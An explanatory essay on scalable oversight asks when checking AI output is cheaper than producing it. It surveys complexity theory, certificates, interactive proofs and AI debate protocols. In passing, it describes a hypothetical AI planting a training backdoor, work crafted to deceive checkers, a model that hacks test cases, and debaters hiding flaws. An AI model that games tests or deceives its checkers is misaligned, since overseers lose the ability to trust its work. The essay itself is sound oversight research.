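# When checking an AI output is cheaper than producing it

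## What it means for checking to be cheaper

Checking a piece of work means deciding whether to accept it, as a teacher does with an exam script. The effort this takes matters a great deal to people who supervise AI systems, because the systems produce far more text and code than anyone could redo by hand, including some that the supervisors could not have produced at all. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to refer to methods that let a weaker checker supervise a stronger producer. Many of these methods assume that judging work takes less effort than doing it.

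Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation", and he called this a very general property that holds across many domains. He argued mostly from examples. Most computer scientists believe that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to confirm, includes some that are slow to solve. Football spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, yet promotions and firings are not random. He also drew on peer review. Leike relied heavily on the principle because he wanted people with AI assistants to judge the research of similarly capable AI systems. If judging is easier, the assisted judges keep an advantage,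 and their judgments can be used to train the next system.

Leike named exceptions, where checking is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also worried about two cases closer to his own plan. Work built to deceive the checker may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. And a reviewer who suspects a program of hiding malicious code cannot simply run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

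His later versions of the claim are a little narrower. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he applied it to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. By the time of *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever about alignment overall, but he reported little progress on what he called hard fuzzy tasks after working on them for much of a year. So nobody in this dispute holds that checking is always cheaper, and the disagreement is about which tasks it is cheaper for.

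The AI researcher Jason Wei sorted tasks into three groups in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some are much easier to verify than to solve, such as completing a sudoku or building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, though any layperson can see whether it works. Others take about the same effort to verify as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing a data-processing script that someone else has to check. The rest take longer to verify than to propose. Anyone can come up with the diet "eat only bison and broccoli" in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

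Essays can also be harder to fact-check than to write, and here Wei cites Brandolini's law. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined it in 2013, claiming that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This is an adage, so the factor of ten isn't reliable. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a Covid video that had taken 15 minutes to make, which is nearly a hundred times as long if those were working days. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of false articles written by language models, found a similar gap in money. Articles from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents each to write, and a fact-checking agent then spent over 20 cents checking each one. Web searches made up roughly two thirds of checking costs on average across the benchmark. These figures don't measure how often the agent reached the right verdict.

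Other measurements show that checking can take less work than producing. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compares how many searches AI agents made to answer obscure questions with how many they made to check a proposed answer. On BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches, the model GLM-4.5 needed 75.3 calls to its search tool to solve a problem and 18.0 to verify an answer. On GAIA, an easier set for these agents, the model K2 needed 6.2 and 5.8. Checking saved many searches on the harder set and almost none on the easier one.

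Intuition is a poor guide to which group a task belongs in. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a few random tests can catch a wrong product of two large matrices with far less computation than multiplying them takes, yet Zeng and colleagues wrongly give matrix multiplication as a case where checking takes as much work as solving. Instagram, by contrast, is harder to check than it looks. A layperson can see that the pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so the difficulty of checking it depends on what "working" includes.

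### Four jobs that pass for checking

"Checking" can refer to several different tasks. Suppose a model writes a program that reads the image files strangers upload to a website.

The checker might have to decide, without any help, whether an arbitrary program is free of security holes. That means establishing that no file an attacker could send would exploit one. Zeng and colleagues give this as an example of a task where writing can be fairly easy and checking very hard, since a rigorous answer can take exhaustive formal verification or a full security audit. Leike's encrypted dog is the same kind of task, because the checker has to decide whether an arbitrary object has some property.

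A producer can make checking easier by supplying a certificate, which is extra information that helps confirm the output is correct. For the image reader, this could be a formal proof that no file can make the program write outside its own memory. The producer does the work of finding the proof, and a small program then checks it step by step. Someone still has to write the specification, the exact statement of what the program must satisfy, and the proof covers only what is specified. A proof about memory, for example, doesn't show that the program won't e-mail the user's pictures to a stranger.

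Suppose a second model reports that an image of zero width makes line 212 of a program divide by zero. The checker can feed in such an image and watch the program crash. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to alignment researchers, Leike (2023) used a similar example, in which the reviewer learns both the input and the line where the code goes wrong. Confirming such a report is much easier than finding the bug, but it settles only that one bug. A reviewer who has confirmed thirty reports still has to decide whether to accept the program, and that depends on the bugs nobody reported, as Leike granted in the same talk.

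The last job is to decide whether the program came from the company's own engineer, a model, or an intruder. The text may not contain the answer, because two writers can type the same forty lines. Leike's handwritten signature raises the same kind of question, as do the photographs and voices that deepfake detectors examine.

During his talk, Leike brought up signatures as an exception, and an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because they are very hard to make without the secret key but anyone can verify them. A digital signature changes the checker's job from searching a file's content for clues to verifying its provenance, a record of where it came from. This only helps with signed files. An unsigned photograph could be genuine or fake, so the checker still has to examine the pixels.

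The evidence on both sides looks less contradictory once these kinds of checking are separated. NP is about checking certificates, the bug report about confirming a flaw, and the signature about verifying origin. A failure to tell real photographs from synthetic ones does not show that proofs are hard to check, and easy proof checking gives no assurance about a program that comes without a proof.

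### What a check costs

Checking cost here means the time, computation or money that a checker needs to reach a stated error rate. The definition includes the error rate because a checker could otherwise accept everything at no cost. Published comparisons often leave out the error rate, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) plots the best rate of rejecting wrong solutions that each method reached within a given budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

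Checking has a one-time cost F, such as that of writing an answer key or a suite of tests, and a cost c that recurs with each item. Over N items, the average cost per item is F/N + c. Wei argues that work done in advance can make a hard-to-check task easy to check. Reading code to see if it is correct is tedious, for example, but anyone can check a solution quickly given tests with ample coverage.

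In a hypothetical but plausible case, an engineer spends $600 worth of time writing tests for a programming exercise, and running them on one submitted program costs 10 cents.

| Programs checked (N) | Checking cost per program (F/N + c) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $600.10 |
| 10 | $60.10 |
| 100 | $6.10 |
| 1,500 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.16 |

Whether checking is cheaper than producing the programs depends on the production cost and the number of programs. If a person earning $60 an hour takes an hour to write each program, checking is cheaper overall from the eleventh program on. If a model writes each one for 50 cents, the total costs are equal only at 1,500 programs. If the model's price falls below 10 cents, checking is more expensive for any number of programs, even though the checker is no worse than before. In general, if checking has a fixed cost F and a cost c per program, it is cheaper than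 producing N programs at a cost of g each only when c is less than g and N exceeds F/(g − c).

Writers on this subject do not all make the same comparison when they call checking "cheaper". Leike's examples mostly compare judging with doing the work oneself. VEX-Bench compares judging with what the AI system spent, which is a much harder standard to meet. The first comparison seems right for a supervisor deciding whether to delegate a task. The second becomes important when the supervisor doesn't control the volume of output, as with spam or false news.

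In practice, F and c vary widely. In *PaperBench* (2025), where AI agents try to replicate research papers, the fixed cost is writing a rubric for each paper, and a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini model costs about $66 per submission graded. The cost of checking also depends on who does it. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the model judge took about 2 seconds per factual claim and a human expert about 6 minutes. Even at the US minimum wage, the human's time would cost about 73 cents per claim, compared with roughly a third of a cent for the model, though the comparison is only fair if the two make mistakes at similar rates. For coding agents, the recurring cost can exceed all other costs combined. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that an agent that verified its own work at every step cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as one that did no verification, and that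 using a small local model for the checks still left the cost at 2.1 to 2.3 times as much.

It also matters who does the work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, observes that the effort of writing a scientific paper used to act as a rough filter against bad ones. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers comparably easier to check. An author works out the structure of the argument once, but every reviewer and reader has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma proposes that authors publish the structure alongside the paper, as a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions. In the terms used here, this would increase F for the author and reduce c for each reviewer and reader. So far there is only a prototype. Ma also points out that the time needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers,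 has to fit within the hours that reviewers have, whatever the ratio of checking effort to writing effort.

Delay also makes checking more expensive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) set the cost of verifying a task equal to an expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to show whether it was sound, and until then whoever approved it is answerable for it. The formula is an assumption of their model, and they do not measure its terms, but it explains why a check that needs very little labour can still be unaffordable. They sort tasks by whether a machine does them for less than a human wage and whether verification fits the budget. Tasks that pass both tests are in the "Safe Industrial Zone". Those that are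 cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a reason to deploy the system anyway. Tasks that machines cannot yet do cheaply are called "Human Artisan" if verification is affordable and "Pure Tacit" if it is not.

Wei's five conditions for a task to be easy to verify fit this accounting fairly well. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, so a specification exists. A check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once, which keeps c low. The verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, so the error rate is low. The fifth condition, that the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them, has more to do with training. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and a ranking gives the training process more information. Training against a checker can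 also raise F, because a model may learn to pass a fixed set of tests without doing the work (Leike mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that tends to hack test cases), and someone then has to write new tests.

### Errors, and what they do to accepted work

A checker can fail by accepting a faulty or fake output, which is a miss, or by rejecting a sound or genuine one, which is a false alarm. Many checkers give each item a score, and somebody picks the cut-off for accepting it. Moving the cut-off to catch more fakes also rejects more genuine items, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same cut-off.

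Researchers often report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), a single number that does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine photographs score 0.6 and 0.1, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not provide the cut-off a person needs to accept or reject a photograph. It also does not account for how common fakes are, which matters a lot.

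Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the rate at which the checker accepts correct ones, and m the miss rate. Then the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)m).

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct outputs and misses 10% of faulty ones, so a = 0.9 and m = 0.1. When half of all outputs are correct, 90% of what it accepts is correct. On a harder task, where only one output in ten is correct, that figure drops to 50%, even though the checker's error rates and price per item are the same.

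Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model this effect in AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those a verifier accepts, and retrain on them. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid ones become rare among the candidates, and a verifier with a fixed miss rate accepts errors faster than valid discoveries. They call this the contamination trap. By their threshold, in the notation above, keeping 90% of accepted outputs correct with a = 0.9 requires a miss rate of no more than about 1.1% when one output in ten is correct, and about 0.1% when one in a hundred is. Retraining can make the problem worse, because an accepted error may affect what the system generates next.

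Lowering the miss rate usually costs money. One way to do it is to check everything twice and accept only what passes both times. If the two checks err independently, m falls from 10% to 1% and a falls from 90% to 81%. With one output in ten correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct then rises from 50% back to 90%. Checking twice doubles the checking cost per item and nearly doubles the false alarms. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 50% despite the extra cost. This is a real danger when one AI model checks another, and Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence from blind spots that the two have in common.

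The miss rate also depends on who produces the work. Leike gives a hypothetical case in which a malicious AI system plants a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would read the training code and find nothing wrong. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes could be far lower than the miss rate on deliberate sabotage.

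## Theorems that make checking cheap

Complexity theorists measure how the effort of solving a problem grows with the length n of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if some polynomial-time program can check certificates, which are proposed proofs that the answer is "yes". The program must accept at least one certificate of polynomial length when the answer is "yes" and reject every certificate when the answer is "no".

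### Finding a guest list and checking one

Suppose a host is choosing among Ann, Bo and Cy. At least one of them must come, and Ann and Bo cannot both come. Ann will come only if Cy does, Cy only if Bo does, and Bo only if Cy does. With a, b and c standing for "Ann comes", "Bo comes" and "Cy comes", the five rules are:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b) and (not a or c) and (not c or b) and (not b or c)

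Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true. That choice is the certificate. Here the certificate sets a to false and both b and c to true, and a checker confirms it by going through the five rules once. Finding it takes some reasoning. If Ann came, Cy would come, so Bo would too, and that breaks the second rule. So Ann stays home, and whichever of the other two comes brings the other, so both come.

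With three guests, there are only eight possible lists, so the host could try them all. With a hundred guests, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a computer trying a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking one list against 400 rules would still take a fraction of a second.

Good SAT solvers use much better methods than this, but nobody has found one that is fast on every formula. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that such a method would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Theorists have since found tens of thousands of other problems with the same property. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

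P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote that post on 3 December 2026. He believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". AI had just settled a related question. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. VP ≠ VNP is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

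A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that no polynomial-time program gets every instance of SAT, or of any problem equivalent to it, right. This is a claim about the worst case, so typical formulas could still be easy. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems people care about. A proof also wouldn't by itself show that a given task is hard. Factoring large numbers, for example, is easy to check by multiplication, but it might be in P even if P ≠ NP.

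In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation, partly by appealing to P ≠ NP. If that conjecture is true, checking a solution to SAT is easier than finding one in the worst case. Alignment research may not resemble SAT, though, and Leike grants that his examples don't imply that it does.

A supervisor can check a certificate quickly whether or not P = NP, because the definition of NP requires certificates to be quick to check. If somebody found a fast method for SAT, the host could find guest lists quickly and would still check them the same way.

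### Freivalds' test

Some answers take little computation to check, even without a certificate. Suppose a producer multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B and returns C. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, a thousand for each of C's million entries. Freivalds' checker picks a column r of 1,000 random bits and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires multiplying a matrix by a column three times, at a million multiplications each, for a total of about three million.

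If C is correct, the two sides always agree, so there are no false alarms. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ. The i-th entry of Dr is Dᵢⱼrⱼ, where rⱼ is a random bit, plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. For any fixed values of the other bits, rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 give different totals, so at most one total is zero. At least half of all choices of r therefore expose the error.

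For example, let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer returns 51 instead of 50.

| Random column r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

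Twenty tests with fresh random bits miss an error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. For the large matrices, they take 60 million multiplications, 6% of what the schoolbook method needs. Even Volker Strassen's faster method of 1969 would need just under 300 million.

The miss rate here depends only on the checker's coin flips, so a producer that corrupts C on purpose is no more likely to escape detection than one that makes an accidental error, provided it can't predict r. The twenty tests also err independently, unlike two AI reviewers with the same blind spots. In practice, computers round most decimal arithmetic, so a checker has to tolerate small differences and may miss small errors.

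### Algorithms that return a certificate

Freivalds' test relies on matrix algebra. For many other problems, a programmer can write a certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with every answer.

Suppose a school wants to hold all its exams in two sessions, morning and afternoon, without any pupil having two exams at once. We can draw each exam as a dot, with a line between any two that share a pupil. The program puts one exam in the morning, the exams joined to it in the afternoon, the exams joined to those in the morning, and so on, starting again with any exams it has not reached. If no two joined exams end up in the same session, the timetable is the certificate, and the checker confirms that every line joins a morning exam to an afternoon one.

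If the program finds a line between two exams in the same session, it follows its routes to both exams back to where they meet. This gives a loop with an odd number of lines. Biology might clash with chemistry, chemistry with drama, drama with English, English with French, and French with biology. Sessions would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with five exams. The checker only has to confirm those five clashes, even if the school has 200 exams.

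The timetable check saves little time, because the program and the checker both have to go through all the lines. But it means the school doesn't have to trust the program. A correct checker will reject any wrong answer that a bug produces, and the checker is short enough to inspect by hand. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the proof assistant Lean in the same way, as a small trusted checker for proofs found by an untrusted search.

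This works because both answers have short certificates. With three sessions, a valid timetable still proves "yes", but nobody knows of a short certificate for every "no". Claims that a program has no flaw have the same problem.

### Asking questions of a stronger producer

A checker who can ask questions can confirm some claims that have no known certificate. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees a difference will always answer correctly, but if the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

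Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, with the producer as the prover and the checker as the verifier. An honest prover should convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover, however powerful, should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, applies this idea to sums with an enormous number of terms. For a small example, take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + y + xy, with x and y each set to 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 7. Suppose the producer claims the total is 8.

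The checker first asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a variable. The correct answer is 5x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The producer needs them to add up to 8, so it has to send a different line, such as 6x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 0. The checker now picks x at random from 0 to 999 and gets 10. The producer's line gives 61 at x = 10, but the correct value is 51, so the producer has to defend a new false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 61.

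In the next round, the checker asks for g(10, y). The correct reply is 11y + 20, but the producer needs values that add up to 61, so it sends 21y + 20. The checker picks y = 7 at random. The producer's line gives 167, but the checker computes g(10, 7) = 97 and rejects the claim. The false claim would have passed only if one of the random picks had landed on a crossing point, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 1,000. The producer must commit to each reply before it learns the next random number, because otherwise it could choose a false line that crosses the correct one at that number.

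With two variables, this takes more work than adding four numbers, but with 100 variables the protocol has only 100 rounds, while the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Logical formulas can also be turned into polynomials by replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "and" with multiplication, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The host's rules then become a polynomial that equals 1 for each acceptable guest list and 0 for every other list, so its sum counts the acceptable lists. The checker can therefore confirm a "no" for SAT by confirming that the sum is 0, using arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable, though the producer still has to compute the huge sum.

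Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE, a theorem published in 1992. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker can verify answers by questioning one producer with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as problems such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limit on the number of turns.

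Real producers have limited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in their 2008 work on delegating computation, which lets a customer check the result of a computation run by an untrusted server without redoing it. The protocol treats the computation as layers of simple operations. It uses sum-check to turn a claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the customer already has. The server does only polynomially more work than the computation itself takes. The customer's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers, so the protocol saves the customer the most work when many operations can run in parallel.

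If the cheating producer also has limited computing power, cryptography can make proofs for any NP statement very short. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that such proofs are already widely used in practice.

All these protocols need the computation written out exactly, but people who supervise AI often have only human judgement to go on. A reviewer can say whether clause 14 of a contract is clear, but in sum-check the checker evaluates the polynomial at points like x = 10, which don't correspond to any question a reviewer could answer. Theorists model such a reviewer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult an arbitrary black box.

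### Two producers who disagree

A second producer gets around this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. One of its examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. When she has to give separate counts for the two halves, at least one must be wrong. Say she claims 16 primes up to 50, where there are 15. Bob points to that half, and she splits it again. After seven halvings, she is defending the claim that 49 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up at each step and that 49 is 7 × 7. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes about n rounds.

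Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE after a debate of polynomial length, if both sides play optimally. PSPACE is also the class of problems whose answers a single producer can prove by answering random questions, so for exactly defined computations, adding a second debater doesn't let the judge check more problems. But Chen and colleagues explain that the debate result still holds when the judge is a black box, because the judge only answers ordinary questions.

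The judge can also decide after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob then names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, Alice's result for it, and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s elementary steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

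These theorems put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Bob, for example, has to count primes to know which half of a range contains Alice's lie. The theorems also assume that both debaters play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and they treat it as an open empirical question whether, in real debates, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

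Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) limits the work an honest debater must do. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement. One debater writes out all the steps, the other identifies one as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater wins with work of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is, so a human rater checking a contract would look at a fixed number of sentences regardless of its length.

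People disagree, so the paper also covers random judgements. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree. If the other debater objects, raters vote on that one study, and the first debater wins if the vote is close enough to three quarters.

The number of votes needed grows with K², where K measures how far the final conclusion can shift when the chances of individual judgements shift slightly. If K is constant, the number of votes does not grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula gives about 20 million votes on the disputed step, if its logarithm is natural. That number serves the proof and isn't meant as a practical recommendation. If K is as large as the square root of T, the guaranteed saving disappears.

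The honest debater must also predict human judgements accurately and write out the whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Splitting a claim and examining one part at a time takes less work than writing everything out, but it can fail in a way that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a number x that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. He would have to factor x to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable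 time.

In the prover-estimator protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the part she picked, until a human judges the last claim. Alice earns points when she correctly says which way Bob is wrong, and loses points when she gets it backwards.

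Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a one-in-ten chance of being the false one. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by at most a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it where she can't find it either.

If the argument is stable, the theorem guarantees a certain average reward, against any Bob, to an honest Alice who can answer every part of her argument correctly. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to roughly what her share of correct answers earns her, whether or not the argument is stable. An unstable argument can therefore make the protocol reject a true claim, but it does not help a false claim win on average.

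An argument is stable if, when each part changes its answer with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for a fairly small ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would mean reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument whose q steps must all be right has ρ = q, because each step might be the one that fails, and the protocol then has no real advantage over the older kind of debate. Beth Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for alignment researchers. She wrote that the stability condition excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs instead.

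Bob's extra work is moderate only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts. With q parts, it grows as q·2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two parts, about 164,000 for five, and more than 10 billion for ten. Each extra round also shrinks the reward gap between honest and dishonest play, and a smaller gap means more work for Bob.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a way to train one. It constructs him with a procedure that would need the right answers in advance. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the earlier definition of stability.

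The two debaters must also have roughly the same knowledge. In the discussion under the summary, Irving said that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that for tasks that rely on human judgement, one producer can be enough, without a second debater, if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements were wrong. In the version that needs the least checking, which assumes that a cheating producer has limited computing power, the checker spot-checks a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. If the answer can withstand errors in 2% of judgements, the number of checks is a constant multiple of 50, however many judgements went into the answer. They note that without such a margin, an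 earlier impossibility result applies. A conclusion can depend on every judgement, and then the checker has to check them all.

### What the specification and the producer must supply

Each of these results requires someone to specify exactly what counts as correct. Freivalds' checker tests whether C equals AB, but not whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk, and note that no proof checker can rule it out.

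Debate uses the judge's answers to small questions in place of a written specification, so any mistakes in those answers affect the result. One reader of the prover-estimator summary asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that such systematic bias can make the result unsafe even if the debate works as intended.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest once deployed, and the deployment setting must tolerate some errors. The debate theorems mainly support the inference from skill at debate to honesty.

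The producer must be able to supply the certificate or answer the questions. That is easy when solving the problem also produces the certificate, as with the exam timetable, but a language model may not produce one this way. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated text. The model could translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation, so a checker who insisted on one would have to reject it.

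## Theorems that make checking hard

Some objects are easy to make but hard to recognise, even when the requirement is precise. Suppose a customer wants every pair of 1,024 points linked in red or blue, with no set of 20 points whose links to each other are all the same colour. Flipping a coin to colour each of the 523,776 links will almost certainly produce such a colouring, but the customer may struggle to confirm that it meets the requirement.

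### The random colouring

Any 20 points have 20 × 19/2 = 190 links between them. The links are all red with probability 1/2¹⁹⁰ and all blue with the same probability, so a given set of 20 is single-coloured with probability 1/2¹⁸⁹. The number of such sets is a little under 1,024²⁰/20!, which is about 2²⁰⁰/2⁶¹, or 2¹³⁹. The probability that at least one set is single-coloured is at most the number of sets times the probability for each, which is about 2¹³⁹/2¹⁸⁹, or 1/2⁵⁰. The colouring therefore fails less than once in a million billion attempts.

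Paul Erdős used this kind of argument in 1947 to prove that such colourings exist. His proof doesn't identify any of them, as *Two-Source Dispersers for Polylogarithmic Entropy and Improved Ramsey Graphs* (2015) points out.

A checker can build up single-coloured sets one point at a time and abandon a set as soon as a second colour appears. A random colouring of this size has only about 2³⁹ single-coloured sets, usually none with more than 15 points, so this search takes about ten minutes at a billion sets a second. Examining every set of 20 at the same speed would take some 10²⁵ years, because there are about 2¹³⁹ of them.

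Checking becomes hard again with more points. With 2²⁰ points, about a million, and a limit of 40 instead of 20, a computer could still flip all 550 billion coins in about ten minutes, but the better search would have to visit about 2¹⁵⁸ sets. *On efficient constructions of short lists containing mostly Ramsey graphs* (2012) gives the checking time as quasi-polynomial, which here means roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

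The producer could try to supply a certificate, such as a proof in resolution, a simple system that combines two rules to eliminate a variable that one contains and the other negates. For example, it combines the guest-list rules (a or b or c) and (not a or c) into (b or c). The producer would certify a colouring by writing "some 20 points are single-coloured" as a formula and deriving a contradiction from it. Pudlák and colleagues (2013) prove in *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey* that the length of such proofs grows faster than any fixed power of n, whichever valid colouring the producer picks. Most SAT solvers in practical use essentially search for resolution proofs, so they can't confirm large colourings quickly either. A stronger proof system might still have short proofs.

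The customer can avoid all this by flipping the coins herself, because then she knows the chance of failure without looking at the result. She can't be as sure of a stranger's colouring, because the stranger might have picked 40 of the million points and painted all 780 links between them red. Anyone told which 40 points were picked can confirm this by checking those links, but theorists generally assume that no polynomial-time method finds such a hidden set.

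### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't, in general, easier than producing. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello". But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any given program halts. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D halts, and halts if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

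Wentworth concludes that people read too much into P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy.

Several commenters objected that his comparison involves two different tasks. One pointed out that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, confirming an answer never has to be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Wentworth's example is consistent with this rule because his producer picks one convenient program, while his checker has to handle any program. But supervisors are often in that checker's position, since the producer chooses what to submit.

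### Why "this has no flaw" is harder to confirm

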